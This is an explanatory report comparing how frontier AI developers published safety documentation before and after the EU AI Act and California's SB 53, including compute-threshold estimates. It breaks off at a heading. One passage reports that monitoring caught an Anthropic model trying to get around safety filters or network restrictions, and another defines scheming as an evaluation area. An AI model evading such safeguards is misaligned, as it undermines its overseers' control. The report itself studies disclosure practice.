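# Frontier AI developers that published little safety documentation before the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and what the laws changed

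## System cards and the laws that made some documentation compulsory

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a public report issued with an AI model that describes the model's capabilities, the safety tests that informed its release, the remaining risks and the safeguards against them. System cards were voluntary at first, and some companies released very capable models without one, or with one that gave little beyond benchmark scores. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, have since made part of this documentation compulsory. The laws may add the most information about companies that had published the least, but that depends on what the documents contain and which companies the laws bind.

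### What the documents contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. A little over forty of them report benchmark scores, and nearly as many cover severe risks. The severe-risk pages focus on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help someone do severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, but concluded that it could not replace the few specialists needed to make a novel one. The card also includes unflattering findings. For example, internal monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic checked. Anthropic ran most of the tests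 itself, with some help from outside groups such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, so readers still have to take much of the card on trust.

Developers can also use a later card to revise an earlier judgment, which a table of benchmark scores could not convey. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

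A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how the model scores on benchmarks, often with little about safety. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) published one with its V4 models. The report explains, with equations, how the new design makes processing very long texts more efficient. It also describes the training data and software, and gives many pages of results in mathematics, coding and Chinese writing. DeepSeek includes a survey of 85 of its own developers and researchers on whether they would make V4-Pro their main coding model. The table of contents has no heading for safety. The limitations discussed at the end are a complicated architecture and some poorly understood techniques for keeping training stable. Neither the benchmark results nor the conclusion addresses whether the model would help a novice culture a pathogen.

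Unlike either of these, a safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks, rather than a document about a particular model. (SB 53 calls it a frontier AI framework, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls it a Safety and Security Framework.) OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. According to excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI sets a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. A model crosses it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

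The framework therefore sets the rule in advance, and the system card reports how one model performed against it. Readers need the card to tell whether a model has come near the threshold, and they need the framework to compare the test results with what the developer had already said would be too dangerous to release.

### How the practice arose

The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which recommended that anyone releasing a trained model attach a record of one or two pages. The team, most of whom worked at Google, had a rather different worry in mind, prompted by cases such as commercial face-recognition systems whose failures on darker-skinned women came to light only after the systems were in use. They therefore wanted the card to report performance by group, along with intended uses, evaluation data and ethical considerations. They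 did not want it to require developers to reveal trade secrets, and they conceded that describing the training data might not be possible in practice.

They also argued that developers would have a reason to comply without a law, because a good card helps potential users choose between models and so can attract customers. That reasoning works fairly well for accuracy and bias, which customers care about. It works less well for severe misuse, because most victims of an attack are not customers and can't put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy.

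NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by the US government's telecommunications and information agency, traces system cards to a 2022 proposal by Meta. Meta argued that a product usually combines several models and that a card for each model doesn't show how they behave together. OpenAI brought the format to large language models. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card after the appendix, which covers risks from disinformation to weapons proliferation. OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote to its *GPTV System Card* (2023), written for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

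Since nobody enforced a standard, the content varied, sometimes within one company. NTIA contrasts Meta's card for its first LLaMA model, which gave the share of training data from each source (67% from one web collection, 4.5% from GitHub), with the documentation for Llama 2, which mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The agency complained that readers cannot tell whether a developer withheld missing information or did not know it.

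Later evidence suggests that model documentation tends to cover safety less fully than technical details. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Sections on architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements each appeared in more than 90% of the cards. About 65% had a section on safety evaluation, and many of those sections were superficial. Most models on the site are far from the frontier, so the figures describe general documentation habits rather than what the largest companies do.

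Safety frameworks followed a similar path a few years later. METR dates the first to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six that had promised one but not published it, among them Mistral AI of France and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax.

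Published frameworks could still have little substance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them. A hypothetical company that copied the best practice of every peer would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The paper also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to judge whether a company had kept them.

### Why a developer might publish nothing

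The plainest reason is the work involved. Anthropic's risk assessments draw on automated tests, trials with human participants and attacks by outside experts, which take staff and time just before a release, when a company has little of either to spare. Mamirov and colleagues add that engineers, safety staff and communications staff tend to work separately, so nobody is responsible for the whole document, and that a developer faces little penalty for leaving things out. They offer these points as an explanation and did not test them.

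Developers most readily cite secrecy as their reason for publishing little. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing both competition and safety. But its GPT-4 report also included a long system card, which shows that a developer can keep secret how it built a model and still disclose what the model can do. DeepSeek published V4's architecture in detail but no safety results alongside its benchmarks, a choice that fear of helping competitors can hardly explain.

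Legal exposure is harder to establish as a motive. A published test that reveals a danger is also evidence that the developer knew of it, and a published promise gives a court or a regulator something to enforce. But the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act* (2025), expects individuals to seek damages from providers that breach the Act and suggests that thorough documentation may help a provider defend itself. A cautious lawyer could probably recommend either publishing or withholding documentation, depending on what the tests had found.

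Finally, a developer may believe that its model poses no severe risk. This view can be reasonable, since one more weak model changes little if stronger ones are already on the market. Anthropic skips some of its most laborious tests for models that do not advance the frontier. DeepSeek estimates that V4 is roughly three to six months behind the best models, but it does not give this as a reason for leaving out safety tests.

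The argument is weak because the frontier keeps advancing, so a model that trails it can still become capable enough to be dangerous. As a precaution, Anthropic already treats Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model well below its strongest, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. On one standard coding benchmark, DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4-Pro against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same generation as Sonnet 4.6. Coding scores do not measure knowledge of biology, so this result does not show that V4-Pro is dangerous, but it does mean that being a few months behind is not a good reason to skip testing.

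### Training compute and open weights

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Both laws set thresholds by it because it roughly tracks capability and developers can estimate it before release. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and SB 53 applies above 10^26. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which puts it just under the AI Act's threshold before the later stages of training are counted.

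DeepSeek released V4 with open weights, which means it published the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download and run. Outsiders can test such a model without asking permission, which makes up for some of what a missing system card would have told them. But the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor how people use them. Several of the protections Anthropic lists for Opus 5, such as real-time conversation filters and access controls, work only while the developer runs the model on machines it controls.

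### The two laws and the conditions for new information

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products, came into effect in stages. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the timetable:

- From 2 August 2025, a developer that releases a new model in the EU has to comply.
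- From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce the duties. Latham & Watkins give the same date for its power to impose fines.
- By 2 August 2027, developers have to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

For the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not penalize developers for ignoring them. A model released in July 2025 could lawfully go without the required documentation for two years.

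California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 with no comparable grace period. The law made California the first US state with a statute specifically for frontier AI, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group.

Four conditions must all hold for either law to add to what the public knows about a model. First, the law must apply to the developer, which depends on training compute and, for the heavier duties in California, on revenue. Second, it must require something the developer had not already made public. Anthropic was reporting trials of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices towards biological weapons before either law applied, so a duty to summarise such work changes little in its case. Only this second condition is easier to meet when a developer has disclosed little voluntarily.

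The law also has to require developers to publish the information, and developers have to obey it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice write a detailed safety report on each of their most capable models but have to publish a summary only in limited circumstances. A company could therefore comply in full without the public learning anything.

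## What each developer published before the duties applied

Two outside studies cover what developers had made public in mid-2025, the baseline for judging what the two laws could add. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, checked which dangerous-capability evaluations seven developers had reported in the documents issued with their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on a much wider range of disclosures, of which safety is a small part.

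### The position in mid-2025

The table below combines the two. The entries for Mistral and Alibaba come from the Index. All the page counts come from the Institute, as does most of the information on the other models. The last column follows METR's running list of safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are included for comparison.

| Developer and model | Technical report or card | General safety tests | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testing | Safety framework |
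|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | None | None | None | None | Draft only |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Model card, 14.5 pages; no technical report | 2 pages | Tests mentioned, no results | None listed | Published |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Size and architecture undisclosed | None credited | None credited | None credited | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Technical report, 22 pages | None | None | None | None |
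| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Detailed architecture disclosed | None credited | None credited | None credited | None |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai), GLM-4 | Technical report, 12.5 pages | 1 page | None | None listed | None |
| Moonshot | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | None listed |
| OpenAI, o3 | System card, 31.5 pages | 7 pages | 16 pages | 5 pages | Published |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | System card, 122 pages | 10.5 pages | 36 pages | 2 pages | Published |
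| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card, 17 pages; technical report came later | 2 pages | 8 pages | Half a page | Published |

"None credited" means the company earned no point on any of the Index's five indicators about risk, two of which concern outside testing. This is slightly weaker evidence than an empty entry from the Institute, because the Index credits risk results only if the developer published them together with the model. Google earned no point for its risk results, although the Institute found eight pages of them, probably because Google published them late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the Index team, reports that Google was very late with both the model card and the technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers raised the delay with Google because it had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

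Neither study assessed Moonshot, so its row provides almost no baseline. Zhipu's row is also not fully comparable with the others, because the GLM-4 report dates from 2024 and the other models came out in 2025.

The sharpest divide concerns dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published results that a reader could examine. Meta wrote that it had run tests but gave no figures, and the Institute found nothing at all from xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu. (xAI's next model, Grok 4, also came out without a report.)

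Developers that were open about how their models worked were not necessarily open about the risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba described their architectures in detail, which neither OpenAI nor Google did, but they published no dangerous-capability results. "Published little" is therefore too coarse a description, because DeepSeek published a good deal, though not about safety, while xAI published very little about Grok 3 on either subject. A law requiring technical documentation would lead to new disclosures from xAI but few from DeepSeek, while a law requiring safety results would lead to new disclosures from both.

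### Dangerous-capability evaluations compared

The Future of Life Institute looked at four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automating AI research, and what it calls scheming, meaning a model's ability or tendency to deceive its developers and evade their oversight. For each developer and area, it recorded whether there were evaluations, how much detail the developer gave, and whether there were numerical results and a human or AI baseline to compare them with. It also gave page references for the evaluations.

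Seven developers and four areas make 28 possible entries. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI account for twelve, all with at least moderate detail. Meta has two, on weapons and cyberattacks, both with minimal detail and no quantitative results. The remaining fourteen are blank. DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and GLM-4 had no evaluations in any of the four areas, including biology and chemistry.

The developers' reports differ more in substance than a count of entries suggests. On biology, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4. They included a trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon, sessions in which outside experts from Deloitte probed the model, and questions on practical virology. On cyberattacks, OpenAI tested o3 on a hundred capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and professional difficulty. In these exercises, the model has to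 break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tested whether o3 could carry out a complete attack on two simulated networks. In its card for Llama 4, Meta said only that it had evaluated whether the model could automate cyberattacks, find and exploit security weaknesses, and automate harmful workflows. It did not report how the model performed.

Length is a poor measure of quality, because a developer could fill thirty pages with easy tests. The experts who reviewed the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained that even the leading companies had not shown that their tests predict real-world danger, and that their outside reviewers were not truly independent. The three comparison developers therefore set a fairly modest standard, even though theirs is the best existing practice.

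The July comparison supplies evidence for one indicator in this larger index, which grades companies on how well they manage risk. The December edition covers eight companies, the seven from July plus Alibaba, on 35 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collect public documents and send the companies a survey. Eight researchers and governance specialists then grade each company from A to F in each domain, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The Institute averages their grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

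The grades are less useful here than the underlying table, because a company that mentions its tests without giving results may get the same grade as one that mentions none. For risk assessment in December, Anthropic and OpenAI received a B, Google DeepMind a C+, Z.ai a D+, and xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D.

The Future of Life Institute wants stronger regulation of AI, and on some indicators it gives companies credit for sharing its aims. These indicators include whether a company has signed the EU Code of Practice, its stance on safety legislation, and whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Companies also get credit for answering the Institute's own survey. Because a company could improve its grade by signing the Code without publishing any new test results, the overall grade is unsuitable for measuring what the Code changed. The July table is much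 less exposed to this problem because it records whether a document contains certain tests, and readers can check this on the listed page of the system card.

### The Transparency Index

The Index covers far more than safety. Wan and colleagues score each company by how many of 100 indicators it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data, computing power and labour, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Only five indicators deal directly with risks, and another five with safeguards built into the model.

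The team contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven prepared their own reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled reports for six more that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

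IBM scored highest with 95 points, followed by two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and the image-model company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The mean was just under 41.

The ranking on the five risk indicators is more relevant to safety. Anthropic and OpenAI satisfied three each, Google, Meta and DeepSeek one each, and Mistral, Alibaba and xAI none. Of all thirteen companies, twelve published capability evaluations, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores help sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could expose the company to lawsuits. If they are right, companies will keep publishing capability scores without any law, and a legal duty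 can add the most by requiring risk results.

#### Members of the Frontier Model Forum

Five of the thirteen companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on the safety of frontier AI. These members average 38.4 points for openness, compared with 42.1 for the eight non-members.

The non-members' average is slightly higher only because of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Without those three, it falls to 20.8. Members' scores range from 31 to 46, while non-members' range from 14 to 95. Members satisfy 40% of the risk indicators and non-members 27.5%, even with IBM's perfect score included.

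Wan and colleagues think that the large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, and its members may simply tend to be large, closely watched American companies. Among the developers in the table above, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba were outside the Forum and scored below the overall mean, but Meta, which was a member, also scored below it.

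#### How far to trust the scores

Participation affects the scores a good deal. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. A company that fills in the form can reveal facts that outsiders could not have found. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not prepare their own reports, so their lower scores may partly reflect unwillingness to take part. Participation matters most for questions about training data and computing power. It matters less for safety results, which are of little use to outsiders unless the company has already published them.

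The Index also changed its questions in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the team made several stricter. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 partly because the marking was harder and new companies were added. But some companies also disclosed less. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, had published the kinds of request that Llama 2 should refuse, but published no equivalent for Llama 4. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 after its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one.

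Rishi Bommasani, who co-leads the Index, was also one of the thirteen independent experts who wrote the EU Code of Practice, as the paper discloses. He therefore has an interest in the Code looking effective, and his role might have influenced the choice of indicators. The team aligned several of them with the EU's template for describing training data, so a company that follows the template will probably score higher next time. The higher score would reflect a real gain in openness, but of a kind the Index was designed to measure.

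In this edition, companies that had signed the Code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. Wan and colleagues believe the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed, since it appeared midway through their research and the penalties were still a year away. If they are right, the companies that signed were already more open, though without IBM the gap shrinks to about four points.

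### The Seoul commitments

Some of these developers had promised more than they delivered. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu.

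The promised frameworks had to explain how each company would measure the risks of its frontier models, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and how the company would keep risks below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below the thresholds. The signatories were to set the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with input from trusted parties such as their home governments.

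The four later signatories were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. METR lists six signatories without a framework: Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not write a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. Not all the others met the deadline. An earlier version of METR's list still showed Nvidia without a framework and described xAI's as a draft.

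In the 2024 announcement, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". Evidence conflicts on whether the company published a framework. The Future of Life Institute later recorded the company, by then called Z.ai, as having published one and begun to implement it. But the reviewers of the Institute's December 2025 index urged Z.ai to make its full framework public, so METR's entry is probably a better guide to what outsiders could read.

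DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments and so did not break them, although Chinese companies made similar commitments at home (Singer, 2025). Of the signatories in the table, Mistral and Zhipu had no framework by mid-2025, and xAI had only a draft. Meta had published a framework, which kept that part of its promise. But the commitments did not specify what a company had to publish about each model, so Meta could release Llama 4 without any dangerous-capability results and still honour them.

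Nobody could enforce the commitments, and a company that ignored them faced criticism at most. They are a useful comparison for the two laws because signatories agreed to publish a framework, which both laws also require. Twelve of the twenty signatories complied. The other eight included two of the developers that disclosed least about risk, for which a binding duty would matter most.

### How to tell whether a law caused a change

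When a developer publishes more after August 2025, the law is only one possible cause. The company may have hired a safety team, wanted business customers, or reacted to bad publicity. The Index may also have had an effect, since Wan and colleagues report that some companies disclosed how they protect their model weights because they were asked to for the Index. Four tests help separate the law's effect from these other causes: when the document was published, whether it cites the law, whether it contains material that only the law requires, and how developers the law doesn't cover behaved.

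It is easier to show from timing that a law did not cause a disclosure than that it did. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the law is very unlikely to have caused a framework that a company wrote for the Seoul deadline early that year. But the EU AI Act became law in 2024, a year before its duties for general-purpose models began, and a well-advised company would have started preparing in between. A disclosure from spring 2025 may therefore have been partly a response to the Act. Several companies' scores fell between 2024 and 2025, so a rise in 2026 might only return them to their earlier level.

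A citation of the law is the most direct evidence of motive. If a company publishes a document under the title that SB 53 uses, or writes that the document fulfils a particular section of the Act, the law is probably at least part of the reason the document exists. But companies can also relabel something they would have published anyway. Anthropic had a framework before either law applied, and adding a reference to SB 53 would not make the framework an effect of that law. A missing citation also proves little, because a company may prefer to present a legal duty as its own good practice.

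The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they have signed the Code. Hardly any did so voluntarily. In the 2025 Index, eight of the thirteen companies earned no point on the size and composition of their data or on access to it, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data. If those companies begin to publish summaries that follow the EU's template, little else could explain it. It is usually harder to tell whether the laws prompted a company to publish safety information, because they require things that some companies were already doing. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation, a risk also named in the Code, to its safety framework. They take this as evidence of the Code's influence. They may be right, but Google's researchers could have reached the same view from the same literature.

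Of the four tests, only the comparison with developers outside a law's reach estimates what would have happened without the law. It should compare how much each group's score changed. Signatories of the Code averaged 45.0 points in the 2025 Index, and non-signatories averaged 33.8. If both groups gained five points in the next edition, signatories would have become more open and would still be 11.2 points ahead, but the Code would have had no measurable effect.

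Non-signatories are a poor control group for the AI Act itself, because the Act binds them too if they offer a general-purpose model on the EU market. A fair comparison needs developers that the law doesn't bind, and few of those are at the frontier. Those few also differ from regulated developers in where they are based and what they sell, and they may copy the documents that regulated competitors publish, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

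xAI published no safety results for Grok 3, so its record could only stay the same or improve, while Anthropic, with 122 pages, could have improved or declined. The least open developers would probably have caught up somewhat even without new laws. To support the claim that mandates add the most where voluntary practice was weakest, a company like xAI would therefore have to improve more than a similarly secretive developer that no law required to publish.

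## Which developers the laws reach

Both laws classify models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's law covers companies that train very large models, while the EU's covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The EU also adds safety duties for the most capable models, starting at a computation threshold one-tenth of California's, so a developer can be required to do a full risk assessment in the EU but have no duties under California's law.

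### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general-purpose use and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) or other material changes by the developer. Both integer and floating-point operations count, so a company can't stay under the threshold by switching number formats.

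SB 53 covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it has never released a model of that size. The company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It doesn't have to publish a report for a smaller model trained with 10^25 operations, however capable that model is.

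A company deploys a frontier model when it lets someone else use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. This includes releasing open weights as well as selling access, but not sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore give outside testers early access without having to publish anything yet.

The heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, not just revenue from AI, and affiliates include any company under common control. Google, Meta and Alibaba far exceed the threshold because of businesses that long predate their language models. An independent laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold little could train an equally dangerous model and fall below it. It would still have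 to report critical safety incidents to the state and respect the law's protections for whistleblowers. But its transparency report would need only a basic description of the model, and the statute sets no civil penalty if it publishes nothing.

#### Developers outside California

SB 53 has no provision limiting it to companies based in California or expressly extending it to companies elsewhere. Its definition of "deploy" doesn't specify where the third party to whom a model is made available has to be. An existing California law on training data, summarised at the start of the bill, applies to AI systems made available "to Californians for use", but SB 53 has no such phrase.

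A court would probably want some connection with California before it applied SB 53 to a foreign company, and having customers there would be an obvious one. It is less clear whether a company in Hangzhou that only posts model weights on a public website has enough of a connection. Even if it does, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and would then have to collect it from a company that may own nothing in the state.

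American developers outside California could also raise a constitutional objection. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that the US Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress and forbids states to burden interstate commerce excessively. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, shortly before California's governor signed SB 53. Their argument is probably weaker against a duty to publish documents than against a law dictating how companies build their models, because publishing costs a large company fairly little. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could narrow its reach without waiting for a court ruling.

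### The EU AI Act

The Act's duties for model developers apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission considers that amount typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. Some models that fail this test still qualify, and some that meet it do not, such as a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

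The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be based anywhere. Offering a model as a free download counts as placing it on the market if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act is therefore much clearer than SB 53 about foreign companies. A Chinese developer that offers its weights to European businesses is very likely a provider.

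#### The open-source exemption

Every provider has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* also requires technical documentation for the authorities and companies that build on the model, but exempts some open-source models from this requirement. To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model.

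Qualifying open-source developers from outside the EU are also exempt from having to appoint a representative inside it. The Act's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires other non-EU providers to do so before placing a model on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask the representative for documents. The exemption leaves the office without that contact for foreign open-weight developers, who may be the hardest to reach by other means.

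Open-weight developers lose these exemptions when a model has systemic risk, so that classification changes more for them than for closed developers. Every open-weight developer needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also write the technical documentation, appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

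#### How a model comes to have systemic risk

A model qualifies under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had changed other parts of the Act.

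A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met or will meet the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts, since they plan their computing budgets in advance. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold still has to track its compute, including after the model's release.

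The developer can argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced. DeepSeek, for example, could start with its statement that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months. The European Commission says the standard will rise as models improve, and that it will consider benchmark scores and how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. However, the developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer can't cite its safeguards as a reason for exemption, because the classification depends on what the model could do without them.

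The Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold or whose developers failed to notify it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer whose model was designated for its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. *Article 52* of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets. With a complete list, outsiders would not have to guess at developers' compute to know which ones owe a risk assessment.

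All the models in the mid-2025 comparison came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply for those models. Under the guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large training run counts as the same model, so a company that keeps improving a model from early 2025 might argue that the August 2027 deadline also applies to each new version.

### Estimating training compute

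A developer knows how much compute it used, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. The six-times rule of thumb is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is active parameters and D is training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use a small part of the network to process each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its compute more than thirtyfold.

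With 49 billion active parameters, each token costs 6 × 49 billion, or about 2.9 × 10^11 operations. Dividing each threshold by that cost shows how much data a developer could use before crossing it:

- 10^25 operations: about 34 trillion tokens
- 10^26 operations: about 340 trillion tokens

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the EU threshold. Mistral Large 4 has the same number of active parameters, so the same limits apply to it.

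That margin is smaller than the error in the formula. After the main training run, DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of the model for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It fine-tuned each one and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempted answers. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The 33 trillion tokens don't include any of this additional training. If it took more than about 3 × 10^23 operations, equivalent to training on another trillion tokens, V4-Pro crossed the threshold.

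The formula also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and any compute used to generate artificial training data. Most of the omissions make the true figure higher, so 6ND is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. V4-Pro may well be over 10^25, but it remains far below 10^26, because to reach that level, later training would have to use more than nine times as much compute as the main run.

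The table applies the formula to several models. The estimates cover only the main training run and use the developers' own parameter and token counts.

| Developer and model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | EU threshold, 10^25 | California threshold, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 (the base for R1) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
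| DeepSeek, V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Too close to call | Below |
| Alibaba, largest Qwen 3 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Mistral, Large 4 | 49 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Above if over 34 trillion tokens | Above only if over 340 trillion tokens |
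| Mistral, Medium 3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Most developers that disclose enough for this calculation have models below both thresholds. The leading American companies are the most likely to exceed the thresholds, but they don't publish the inputs. The table also covers individual models, so a company with a small model listed may have trained a much larger one. This matters particularly under SB 53, where one very large training run is enough to make a company a frontier developer.

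### Whether anyone has passed 10^26

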